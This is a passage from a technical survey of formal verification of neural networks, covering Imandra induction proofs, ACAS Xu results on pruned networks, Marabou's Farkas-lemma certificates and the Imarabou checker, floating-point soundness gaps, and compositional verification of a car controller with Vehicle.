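Imandra failed to prove the theorem without these lemmas, and the developers used the goals where it got stuck to work out which ones were missing. The waterfall, Imandra's automated induction, found six possible induction schemes, merged them into two and chose the one that follows the network layer by layer. With the lemmas, simplification proved both cases.

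The second lemma is true because a node multiplies each input by a non-negative weight and adds the results, so if no input decreases, neither the sum nor its ReLU can decrease. This argument doesn't depend on the signs of the biases or inputs, so the theorem would still be true without those two conditions. The first lemma would then be unnecessary, because it only carries the conditions from layer to layer. Imandra checks that a theorem follows from its conditions, but the user has to notice when a condition is unnecessary.

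Once the theorem is proved, anyone can apply it to a new network by checking the signs of the weights, which is quick even for a very large network. The theorem does not cover a monotone network that has even one negative weight. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so it rises with x despite its negative weights. Proving that such a network is monotone requires an argument specific to that network.

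### Monotonicity in credit scoring

Lenders need monotonicity. For example, a borrower who uses more of a credit limit should not get a lower risk score as a result. Tan (2026) writes in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* that a lender's validation team would reject a scorecard that broke this rule, however well it fitted the data. The rule suits proof better than testing because it has to hold for every input, not only on average over a test set. It usually applies only to some features. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines it for a chosen list of features while all the others stay fixed.

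Tan's model reads a borrower's history one period at a time and keeps a running level of exposure, such as money owed:

eₜ = α·eₜ₋₁ + g(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the exposure in period t, α is a number between 0 and 1, and g is a function that never decreases. Suppose one history has exposure at least as high as another's in every period. If its level was also at least as high in the previous period, then its level is at least as high in the current one, because both terms on the right are. The induction is over periods instead of layers, so the result holds for histories of any length.

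A ReLU network with non-negative weights can only represent convex functions, whose slope can increase but never decrease. If a first missed payment should add 10 points to a risk score and a second should add only 2, no such network can give those scores. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) describes the restriction as severe. Tan avoids it by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) keeps ReLU but makes every weight zero or negative and uses an even number of layers. Each layer reverses the order of its inputs, so an even number of layers preserves it. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. With four layers, networks of this kind can approximate any monotone function.

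Even a monotone network can break the lender's rule if its inputs are poorly chosen. Suppose one input is the change in a borrower's balance over a year, and the balance rises from 100 to 300, a change of 200. If the balance had started at 200, the borrower would have owed more early in the year, but the change would be only 100 and the risk score could be lower. Like robustness, monotonicity also holds for a useless network, such as one that gives everyone the same score.

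### A structural property for smiles

CheckINN's developers also looked for structural properties of image classifiers, using 144 tiny pictures of happy and sad faces. They defined a smile as two diagonal lines joined by a horizontal one, and wanted to prove that any suitably built network would classify every picture with a smile as happy. The network they trained classified all the pictures correctly, but the patterns it learned to detect did not look like parts of a smile. A recognisable pattern appeared only in a later layer, where a smile produced high values in two corners.

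They then needed a lemma that the final layer gives "happy" a higher score than "sad" if the "happy" weights are larger wherever the pattern's values are high. This is false without further conditions. Suppose the values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the "happy" weights are 1.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the "sad" weights are all 1. Then "happy" scores 3.3 and "sad" scores 6.

Imandra proved the lemma automatically for patterns of any length, provided the high values are exactly 1 and the rest are 0. In another special case, where the weights are all 0 or 1, it could handle only patterns of up to eight values within 300 seconds. Ordinary networks meet neither condition, so using the lemma would mean designing a network to fit it.

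### How the choice of matrix affects the proof

A layer's weights form a matrix, and there are several ways to write a matrix as a program. Desmartin and colleagues compared three of them and found that the choice largely determined which proofs Imandra could finish.

A matrix can be represented as a list of rows, each a list of numbers. Lists suit structural proofs because induction can follow a list from its first item to the rest, but they are inefficient for calculations with particular weights. One ACAS Xu layer has 50 rows and 51 columns, so reaching its last entry means stepping past 49 rows and then 50 numbers, and Imandra has to reason about every step.

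Reasoning about neural networks inside a theorem prover is manageable when the networks are small. On a face-picture classifier with integer weights, a tactic named `blast`, which uses a SAT solver, settled each robustness question in about 90 to 120 seconds. For one happy face, it proved standard and Lipschitz robustness and refuted the two versions of classification robustness. But `blast` never finished on the ACAS Xu networks, even after the developers converted the networks' weights to integers.

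A matrix can also be represented as a function that takes a row and column number and returns the entry. Reading any entry then takes one step, and the function is backed by a map that Imandra's solver can reason about directly. This suits reachability proofs but not induction, because a function can't be split into a first item and the rest.

The developers also gave Imandra the two halves of ReLU's definition as separate facts, one for each sign of x, and stopped it from expanding the definition. Once Imandra had established the sign of x, it could apply the relevant fact without splitting the proof into two cases at every node.

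Using real-valued weights unexpectedly turned the row count into a real number too, because the function that returns the weights also returns the number of rows and columns, and all its results must have the same type. Imandra's termination check then failed on programs that count down through the rows, because a decreasing sequence of real numbers, such as 1, ½, ¼ and so on, can go on forever. The fix required writing a function that rounds real numbers down to integers and proving several lemmas about it.

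A record can avoid this difficulty by storing the dimensions as integers alongside a map of real-valued entries, but operations on the whole matrix become recursive again. None of the ACAS Xu tests that finished with functions finished with records.

### ACAS Xu with a tenth of the weights

Even with functions, Imandra could not handle the full ACAS Xu networks. The developers therefore pruned them to 10% of their original size by removing the weights closest to zero. They compared their results with those that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported for the full networks in *Reluplex*. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is slow and distant. Property 4 forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead.

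| Property | Networks and tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Timeouts | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pruned, Imandra | 0 | 20 | 24 | 11 minutes |
| 1 | full, Reluplex | 41 | 0 | 4 | 160 minutes |
| 4 | pruned, Imandra | 0 | 36 | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | full, Reluplex | 42 | 0 | 0 | 5 minutes |

These results are for real-valued weights. The Reluplex figures come from the original paper by Katz and colleagues, because *CheckINN* gives 32 proofs for property 4 and the original reports 42.

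Reluplex proved property 1 for all but four of the 45 full networks, so at least 16 of the 20 pruned networks with counterexamples came from full networks that satisfy it. Some pruned networks also violate property 4 even though the full networks they came from satisfy it.

This reading is somewhat uncertain because it assumes that SAT means "counterexample" throughout *CheckINN*'s table, as it does for Katz and colleagues. *CheckINN* also reports verifying pruned networks, which would fit better if SAT in its own columns meant that the property held. In that case the reversal would disappear.

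Either way, a verdict on a pruned network does not transfer to the original, as the small network from the robustness example shows. Its output is

y = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

For inputs between 0 and 1, y is never above 1, so the goal "y is at most 1.5" is true. The final −1, which multiplies the second ReLU, is one of the network's smallest weights. Pruning it leaves 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which reaches 2 at (0, 1), so the goal becomes false. Pruning the same weight also makes the false goal "y is never negative" true.

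*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) shrinks a network safely by replacing each removed node with the range of values it could have contributed. Here the second term always lies between −3 and 0, so y lies between 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − 3 and 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁). No value in this range exceeds 2, which proves that y never exceeds 2. Counterexamples still don't transfer to the full network. At (0, 1), the range includes 2, but the full network outputs 1.

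CheckINN's developers describe Imandra as orders of magnitude faster on the pruned networks than Reluplex, a specialised solver, was on the full ones. These are different problems, because the pruned networks have a tenth of the weights, and a search can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover every input. On property 4, Reluplex was about twice as fast as Imandra, even though its networks were ten times as large.

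The paper also gives the time limit as five minutes in the text but five hours in the table's caption. Imandra's averages of 10 and 11 minutes are only possible with the longer limit.

The developers used Imandra's general methods without tuning them for neural networks, so the results are more impressive as a test of a general prover than as a verification of ACAS Xu. They suggested connecting Imandra to a specialised solver, and some of them later used Imandra to check such a solver's proofs.

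### Networks in other provers

Researchers had already done some of this work in other provers. As *CheckINN* recounts, Elisabetta De Maria and colleagues used Rocq to prove structural properties of very small circuits modelled on biological neurons. Wen Kokke and colleagues used F*, a language whose types can include logical conditions. Its type checker could reject matrices of the wrong size and prove the robustness of networks trained in Python.

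MLCert, another Rocq project, concerns generalisation, or how well a network's error on its training data predicts its error on new data. The simplest bound of this kind counts the possible networks. If a network's weights take up b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ of them. Given m independent training examples, the following holds for all of these networks at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

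For 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the last term is about 6 percentage points. The result depends on new cases coming from the same source as the training examples.

MLCert uses an unverified Python script to import networks, according to *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025). A mistake in that script could make the proof apply to the wrong network. Achim Brucker and Amy Stell avoid this in Isabelle by proving that each import from TensorFlow, a machine learning framework, is correct.

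Some recent formalisations concern what whole families of networks can do. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) proves the universal approximation theorem in Isabelle. In its classical form, the theorem states that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any desired accuracy. It guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it.

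Cipollina and colleagues used Lean to study Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recall them from incomplete or noisy versions. Each neuron is either +1 or −1, and the connection between any two has the same weight in both directions. Neurons update one at a time, and each becomes +1 if the weighted sum of the others reaches its threshold. They proved that the network eventually stops changing. To do this, they assigned an energy to every state and showed that each change either lowers the energy or leaves it the same while turning a −1 into a +1. The network can therefore never return to a state it has left, and because n neurons have only 2ⁿ states, it must eventually stop.

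While formalising this argument, the researchers found that textbooks often omit the necessary condition that every neuron must keep being updated. Otherwise the schedule could update one settled neuron forever and never reach another that still had to change. If the neurons update in a fixed, repeating order, a network of n neurons settles within n·2ⁿ updates, or 10,240 for ten neurons.

### Proofs about training

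A proof about a training algorithm applies to any training data that meet the theorem's conditions. A proof in Rocq covers the perceptron, an early single-layer network. It shows that if a straight boundary can separate the two classes in the training data, the algorithm makes only a limited number of mistakes before it finds one. Other researchers used Lean to study decision stumps, which classify inputs with a single threshold, and proved that a rule learned from enough random examples is probably close to correct.

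Cipollina and colleagues proved a more limited result about Boltzmann machines, a version of Hopfield networks with random updates. They showed that when the training data consist of one pattern, the learning rule moves the weights in the direction that increases the pattern's probability fastest, but they did not prove the same for a set of patterns. Their definitions also use ideal real numbers that a computer cannot calculate with, so this part of the work cannot be run as a program.

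Most training programs use backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves in Lean that backpropagation gives the right derivatives for every network built from supported operations, as long as the derivative rule for each operation is correct. ReLU needs a special condition because it has no derivative at zero. TorchLean uses a single definition of each network to train, run and analyse it, which removes the risk of verifying a different network from the one in use.

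The theorem about backpropagation applies to real numbers, but computers round their results. TorchLean includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is very slow. In one experiment, part of the search for a safe controller took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean can also use fast code for graphics processors, but the proofs do not cover that code, and the developers treat its agreement with the formal definitions as an assumption to test. TorchLean's verification methods are also weaker than specialised ones. On 30 problems about classifiers of handwritten digits, the methods inside Lean proved 6, while an external program found bounds strong enough for 13.

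Another approach is to generate the training code from the formal definitions. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) does this in Isabelle for a loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and its derivative. The loss is based on temporal logic rules for how a path should unfold. Even with a correct loss function, the trained network may still break the rules. The generated code also rounds numbers, while the proofs use exact arithmetic, as an earlier paper on the same approach, *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (2022), acknowledges.

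Even if the shop used fully verified software to train its discount network on last year's invoices, the network could still learn any mistakes in the invoices. To show that the network never gives a discount above 20, the shop would need a proof about the trained network itself. Such a proof depends only on the final weights, so it would hold even if the training software had bugs.

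## Checking the verifier's answer

A neural network verifier is a large program, and large programs have bugs. Users therefore need a reason to believe a verifier's report that no input violates a property.

A reported violation is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample, and the VNN-COMP competition depends on this. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues ran the networks themselves and ignored the outputs that the tools listed with their counterexamples.

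An UNSAT verdict comes with no counterexample for the user to run. The user can instead compare it with other tools' results or request a certificate, which is data that lets a simpler program check the verdict independently.

### Wrong answers from real verifiers

At the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers. No tool found a counterexample to any of the problems, so comparing the tools' results revealed no errors. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in the way Marabou used an external solver.

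Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues built networks with known counterexamples. They picked a random point close to each of their examples and trained the network to get that point wrong, while also training it to be right at the nearby points that standard attacks find. These two aims conflict. Attacks easily find a planted point if the network is badly wrong there, so they trained it to be only slightly wrong. The resulting 26 networks had 206 counterexamples that a stronger attack failed to find. The set also includes ordinary problems, so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

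A verifier that reports a proof for any of the 206 planted problems has a bug. The tests exposed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and the competition's recent winner, α,β-CROWN. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence of correctness than failing is of a bug, because a tool that answers "unknown" to every planted problem also passes.

Other wrong answers come from rounding. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. Many verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic but treat the results as exact. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit this. They used the verifier MIPVerify on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour pictures. They dimmed each picture until MIPVerify could only just confirm that no small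 change would alter its label, then searched nearby for a picture that the running network mislabelled.

The experiment used 32 pictures for each of two classifiers and five standard ways of computing each network, for 320 cases in all. In 82 of them, it produced a mislabelled picture where MIPVerify had reported that none existed. The fastest of the five methods on graphics processors has larger rounding errors than the others, and it accounted for 32 of the 82.

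These pictures lie at the very edge of what MIPVerify would confirm, so such failures are probably rare by accident, but an attacker can seek them out. CROWN, a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, uses looser bounds and confirmed 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard fooled CROWN too when they designed the network themselves. A company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outside supplier's network faces this risk.

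Jia and Rinard warn that verifying changes of up to 0.1 and, as a precaution, claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 does not guarantee robustness. One reason is that a network's designer can scale its scores so that tiny rounding errors become large.

### The Farkas lemma

Marabou can now produce certificates for its UNSAT verdicts. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, with the aim that a simple, independent program could check them. The certificates rely on the Farkas lemma:

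**a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them yields a contradiction**

The combination may multiply an equation by any number, but an inequality only by numbers that are at least 0, because a negative number would reverse the inequality.

The toy network from the robustness example shows how this works. Let f₁ and f₂ stand for ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂), so that y = 2f₂ − f₁. For inputs between 0 and 1, f₂ is at most 1 and f₁ is at least 0. Suppose the query asks for an input where y is at least 4. Any such input must satisfy

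2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0

but the bounds force the left side to be at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2. No input can satisfy both, so the answer is UNSAT.

The same argument can be written as the sum of the equation, two times the inequality 1 − f₂ ≥ 0, and the inequalities f₁ ≥ 0 and y − 4 ≥ 0. Every variable cancels, leaving −2 ≥ 0.

If the system had a solution, each equation would contribute exactly 0 to the sum and each inequality at least 0, so the total could not be −2. A checker needs only this half of the lemma, that such a combination rules out a solution. The other half guarantees that a suitable combination exists whenever a linear system has no solution.

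Checking the multipliers takes only multiplication and addition, although finding them can take a long search. Marabou's certificate contains a contradiction vector, which lists one multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and uses the variables' bounds to calculate the largest value the combined left side could have. If that value is negative, the check succeeds.

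### Proof trees

The Farkas lemma applies only to linear systems, but a ReLU is linear only on each side of zero. Marabou therefore splits the problem into cases, and its certificate is a tree with a case split at each internal node and a contradiction vector at each leaf.

The query with y at least 4 needs no split. A harder one asks for an input where x₁ is at least 0.2 and y is at least 0.25. Marabou represents the network with five equations, in which a₁ and a₂ are the differences between each ReLU's output and its input, and are never negative:

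1. 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
2. x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0
3. 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0
4. f₁ − z₁ − a₁ = 0
5. f₂ − z₂ − a₂ = 0

These equations have a false solution at the input (0.2, 0). There z₂ is −0.2, so f₂ should be 0, but the equations also allow f₂ = 0.8, which makes y equal to 1.2. Splitting on the sign of z₂ removes such solutions:

| Case | Multipliers for equations 1 to 5 | Combined left side | Largest possible value |
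|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ ≤ 0, so f₂ = 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2f₂ − f₁ − y | 0 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| z₂ ≥ 0, so a₂ = 0 | −1, 2, 1, 1, −2 | x₂ − 4x₁ + 2a₂ − a₁ − y | 1 − 0.8 + 0 − 0 − 0.25 = −0.05 |

Both values are negative, so neither case has a solution. The multipliers don't have to be exact. If rounding changed each 2 in the second row to 1.99, the largest possible value would still be negative, at −0.05. A verifier can therefore search with fast, inexact arithmetic, as long as the checker uses exact arithmetic.

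A tree can also contain bound-tightening lemmas, which narrow a variable's range and so reduce the number of splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example from a different small network, in which the input of one ReLU is −2 times the output of another. A ReLU's output is never negative, so this input is at most 0, and the ReLU that receives it must output 0. The first step is linear, so a Farkas-style vector can justify it, but the second needs a separate rule about ReLU.

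### Imarabou

Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic and has no proof of correctness. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced it with Imarabou, a checker written in Imandra's language. Imandra can run Imarabou and prove theorems about it, and its exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors in the check.

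The 2024 version came with proofs about Imarabou's use of the Farkas lemma, the claim that the two branches of a split cover every case, and eight bound-tightening rules for ReLU, but it had no proof that the complete checker was sound. The version published in 2025, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, proves soundness for trees without bound-tightening lemmas, meaning that if Imarabou accepts such a tree, the query at its root has no solution.

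The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, the Farkas lemma shows that there is no solution. At a split, any solution to the original query would also solve the query in one of the two branches, and by the induction hypothesis neither branch has a solution. Imandra derived this induction scheme automatically, but the developers had to supply many lemmas. One difficulty was that Marabou identifies a bound by its position in a list, while Imandra's proofs work through lists recursively.

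A slip in the published paper shows why it helps to have a machine check the details. For the case where a ReLU's input is at least 0, the printed lemma sets the input's *upper* bound to 0 instead of its lower bound. An input of 0.5 would then fall into neither branch, making the lemma false. The code and the printed proof both set the lower bound correctly, so the slip affects only the text.

Marabou needs bound-tightening lemmas for larger problems. Imarabou can process these lemmas, but the 2025 paper leaves the proof of their soundness to future work, despite the earlier proofs of eight rules. The paper's tests ran with lemma processing switched off.

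Imarabou is also slow. In the 2024 evaluation, on 90 UNSAT queries from a robot-navigation network, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and Imarabou about 106. The 2025 evaluation gives these averages:

| Network | Certificates checked | Marabou's own search | C++ checker | Imarabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision prediction, 137 ReLUs | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation, 32 ReLUs | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

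Imarabou's average time for robot navigation fell by about three quarters, but the two evaluations used different sets of queries, so the improvement may not come entirely from better code. Running Marabou and then Imarabou takes five to six times as long as running Marabou alone. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and the use of lists cause most of the delay. The 2025 tests left out 50 certificates that were larger than 5 megabytes.

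Both checkers accepted every certificate, so Imarabou found no mistake that the C++ program had missed, but it gives a better reason to believe the verifier's answers.

### Smaller certificates and other verifiers

Certificates for neural networks tend to be extremely large, which limits their use, as Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note in their work on shrinking them. Proving the property for a simplified network can also produce a smaller certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* describes a two-part certificate. One part proves that the simplified network has the property, and the other proves that this network allows every output the original could produce.

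For example, if the simplification replaces −f₁ in the toy network with the range from −3 to 0, the second part has to prove that −f₁ never leaves that range. Without this proof, a mistake in the simplification could make the whole certificate worthless. The project, which its developers call work in progress, uses CORA to simplify networks and Marabou to produce proofs.

Most verifiers do not produce certificates that Imarabou could check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format that does not depend on the solver. Its certificates consist of fractions, and a checker uses exact arithmetic to confirm contradictions and any tighter bounds the solver derived. Networks with curved activation functions are harder to cover because verifiers bound the curves with approximations, and Marabou does not yet generate proofs for these approximations.

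### Proving part of a verifier correct

Researchers can try to prove that the verifier itself is correct instead of checking each answer. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a program as complex as Marabou. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine in the VERAPAK Neural Network Verifier* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a model of one component.

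To check a property, VERAPAK divides the inputs into boxes and passes each box to another verifier. If that verifier can neither prove the property for a box nor find a counterexample in it, VERAPAK splits the box into smaller ones and tries again. A mistake in the splitting could leave out some inputs, and any counterexample among them would be missed even if the other verifier made no mistakes.

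Davis and colleagues modelled the cutting procedure in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They proved that the pieces lie inside the original box, do not overlap, and have the same total volume as the box. Together, these properties imply that the pieces leave no gap. For example, cutting each side of a 10-by-8 rectangle into four gives 16 pieces, each 2.5 by 2, with the same total area as the rectangle. Dafny checks the model, which is about 400 lines long, in just over two minutes.

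They also proved that the process always ends, because a computer cannot keep halving a floating-point number forever. With 32-bit numbers, an interval from 0 to 1 can be halved at most 149 times. For a picture of 784 pixels, the limit is 116,816 successive cuts, and each cut doubles the number of boxes. The proof therefore rules out an endless loop, but the process could still take too long to be practical.

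The proof assumes the other verifier is sound and that a sorting function from the Python library NumPy works correctly. It also uses real numbers, while VERAPAK uses floating-point arithmetic. Davis and colleagues looked for differences by running each function of the Python program on 100,000 generated boxes, and found no violations. But the tests had to tolerate small rounding differences, so they could miss a narrow gap between two boxes.

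Python's ordinary arithmetic can produce such a gap. Suppose the procedure cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten slices. The slice that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.5 + 0.1, which Python calculates as 0.6, but the next starts at 6 × 0.1, which Python calculates as 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because Python's usual number format has no value between the two, but neither the proof nor the tests rule out a wider one.

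### Real numbers, rounded numbers and hardware

The network's own arithmetic can be inexact even when the checker's is exact. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the verified network and the deployed network are different mathematical objects. A goal can be true over the real numbers, with a particular kind of rounding, or on the hardware in use, and none of these guarantees the others.

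A three-term sum shows the difference. Suppose the goal is to prove that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is at least 0.5.

| Arithmetic | Result | Is the goal true? |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 1 | yes |
| 32-bit floating point, from left to right | 0 | no |
| 32-bit hardware that may add in any order | 0 or 1 | not always |

A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so a computer that calculates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right rounds the sum to 2²⁴ and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel can change the order of the additions from one run to the next, so the same network may give slightly different outputs for the same input.

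Careful verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the bounds may still not hold for the deployed network, because the device may do the arithmetic in a different order. For example, a verifier that subtracts first may find that a sum is exactly 1, which is correct for real numbers but wrong for a device that works from left to right. A verifier that follows the device's order gets a range from 0 to 2, which contains both the real-number result and the device's. This method requires knowing which orders the device might use. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies unpredictably.

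They also show that an attacker can exploit the difference. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour, for example by swapping the two labels on one kind of hardware. None of the verifiers they tested detected this.

Jia and Rinard describe a way to make all three claims agree. Suppose every value passed between layers is a multiple of some number s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Each exact sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the hardware's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of addition. The designer has to accept coarser weights, and there is less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.

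For ordinary networks, even stating the claim about rounding precisely is difficult. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users specify the type of number, but the networks come in ONNX, a file format with no formal definition of what a network computes. Roy and colleagues report that a working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX but had not announced a release date by 2026.

### What a user still has to trust

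Suppose Marabou reports UNSAT and Imarabou accepts the certificate, with no bound-tightening lemmas involved. The user no longer has to trust Marabou's search, but several other mistakes remain possible:

| Possible mistake | Would Imarabou catch it? |
|---|---|
| Marabou makes a rounding error or leaves out a case during its search | yes |
| The query contains wrong bounds for the network's internal values | no |
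| A program misreads the network file or the specification | no |
| Imandra has accepted a false theorem about Imarabou | no |
| The compiler or computer that runs Imarabou is faulty | no |
| The deployed network rounds in a way that changes its answer | no |
| The specification does not express what its author meant | no |

Marabou calculates the internal bounds from the input ranges before its search begins, and Imarabou's theorem assumes they are correct. Suppose a bug gave the toy network's f₂ an upper bound of 0.4 instead of 1, and the query was for an input where y is at least 0.9. The left side of 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0 would then be at most 0.8 − 0 − 0.9 = −0.1, so Imarabou would accept the certificate that no such input exists, which is correct given the faulty bound. But the real network outputs 1 at the input (0, 1), so that input satisfies the query.

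Desmartin and colleagues plan to close this gap by extending the soundness proof from Marabou's equations to specifications written in Vehicle, a language for stating properties of neural networks. Until then, cautious users can recalculate the internal bounds with a separate program that uses exact arithmetic, which is much easier than repeating Marabou's search. They should also confirm that the weights in the query match those in the deployed network, because after retraining, the old network's certificate is still valid but doesn't apply to the new one.

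## From a proof about the network to a proof about the whole system

A car can leave the road even if its steering network stays within proven bounds, because the outcome also depends on the wind, the sensors and how the car responds. Compositional verification handles this in two steps. A neural network verifier proves that the network has a certain property, and a theorem prover then shows that the whole system is safe with any controller that has this property. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the two steps as one formula:

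**ψ(N), and for every controller f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))**

N is the trained network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the physical world. Φ is the safety property of the whole system, and ψ is the property of the network alone. The second part does not mention the network's weights, so people can prove it before training the network, and it remains true after retraining.

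### A car in a crosswind

In the paper's running example, a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, and the controller changes the car's sideways speed. The goal is to prove that if the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road, however long it drives. Boyer and Moore, who invented the waterfall, studied this problem with a colleague in 1990, using a hand-written controller. The new version uses a neural network that receives the current and previous readings. The network must have this property:

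**if both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, then output + 2 × current reading − previous reading is strictly between −1.25 and 1.25**

For example, if the reading goes from 1 to 2, the network must reduce the sideways speed by between 1.75 and 4.25.

The property is strong enough for a simple reason. If neither the wind nor the car's own sideways speed changed, the car would move as far in the next step as in the last one. With the controller's output and the change in wind included,

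next position = 2 × current position − previous position + output + change in wind

The network receives readings instead of true positions, which can shift the result by up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, and the road extends 3 metres from the centre. The rest follows by induction, because if the last two positions were on the road, both readings were within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the network's property applies and the next position is on the road too.

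The property requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of the formula "previous reading − 2 × current reading", and that formula would keep the car on the road without any network. Daggitt and colleagues deliberately chose a small example. In a real car, a network would be worth having only if it used that margin for something else, such as a smoother ride.

The two proofs fit together with no margin, so even a small mismatch means they can no longer be combined. If the sensor can be off by 0.3, the errors can add 0.9, and the car can end up 3.15 metres from the centre. Readings can also reach 3.3, where nothing has been proved about the network's output.

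Timing matters just as much. If the car has drifted from 1.5 to 2.5 metres and the controller misses one update, the car drifts another metre in a steady wind and leaves the road. Units matter too. If the sensor reports feet, a car one metre from the centre produces a reading of 3.28, which is already outside the range the verifier covered. Both proofs remain valid in all these cases, but their combined result no longer applies to the car.

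### One specification for three tools

A mismatch in scaling is harder to notice. Networks usually work best on inputs between 0 and 1, so the car's software converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network. The theorem prover works in metres, while the verifier works only with the converted numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call this the embedding gap. People usually write the property separately for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and rely on their judgement that the three versions agree.

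Vehicle is a language in which they write it once, in metres, together with the conversion. Its compiler then produces all three versions. For the verifier Marabou, it restricts both inputs to the range from 0.09375 to 0.90625 and searches for a case in which

output + 16 × current input − 8 × previous input

is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. An engineer who knows the road would not recognise any of these numbers, and might not notice if one were wrong. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

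Vehicle turns the property into a loss function for training. Training on it does not guarantee the property, so the verifier still has to check the trained network. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translations for training and verification preserve the property's meaning. They had not done this for the translation to theorem provers, for which the 2026 paper gives a short pen-and-paper argument that assumes the compiler's type checker works correctly.

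### Four provers and an axiom

Vehicle could originally export only to Agda. Daggitt and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra in 2026 and proved the theorem about the car in all four. The provers differed mainly in how much supporting code they needed. Much of that code concerns tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as a network's inputs.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
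| Types can include array sizes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Already had a tensor library | no | no | yes | no |
| New lines of code in the prover | 396 | 1,158 | 178 | 1,739 |
| Detects a change to the network file | yes | yes | no | no |

Each prover also needed fewer than 1,000 lines in Vehicle's compiler. Vehicle's connections to training and verification software take up about 64,000 lines, so sharing them across provers saves a great deal of work. Agda has no standard library for real numbers, so Vehicle exports fractions to it. This is safe for ReLU networks but not for functions such as tanh.

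In Imandra, the network becomes an opaque function, which has a type but no definition that the prover can look inside. The verified property becomes an axiom about this function. In outline, the exported file contains:

```
controller : takes a tensor, returns a tensor    (opaque)
axiom safe : for every x, if safe_input(x) then safe_output(x)
```

With an axiom, Imandra does only the induction over time, which it does well, and Marabou handles the arithmetic about weights. The size of the network therefore no longer limits Imandra, which could not handle the full ACAS Xu networks.

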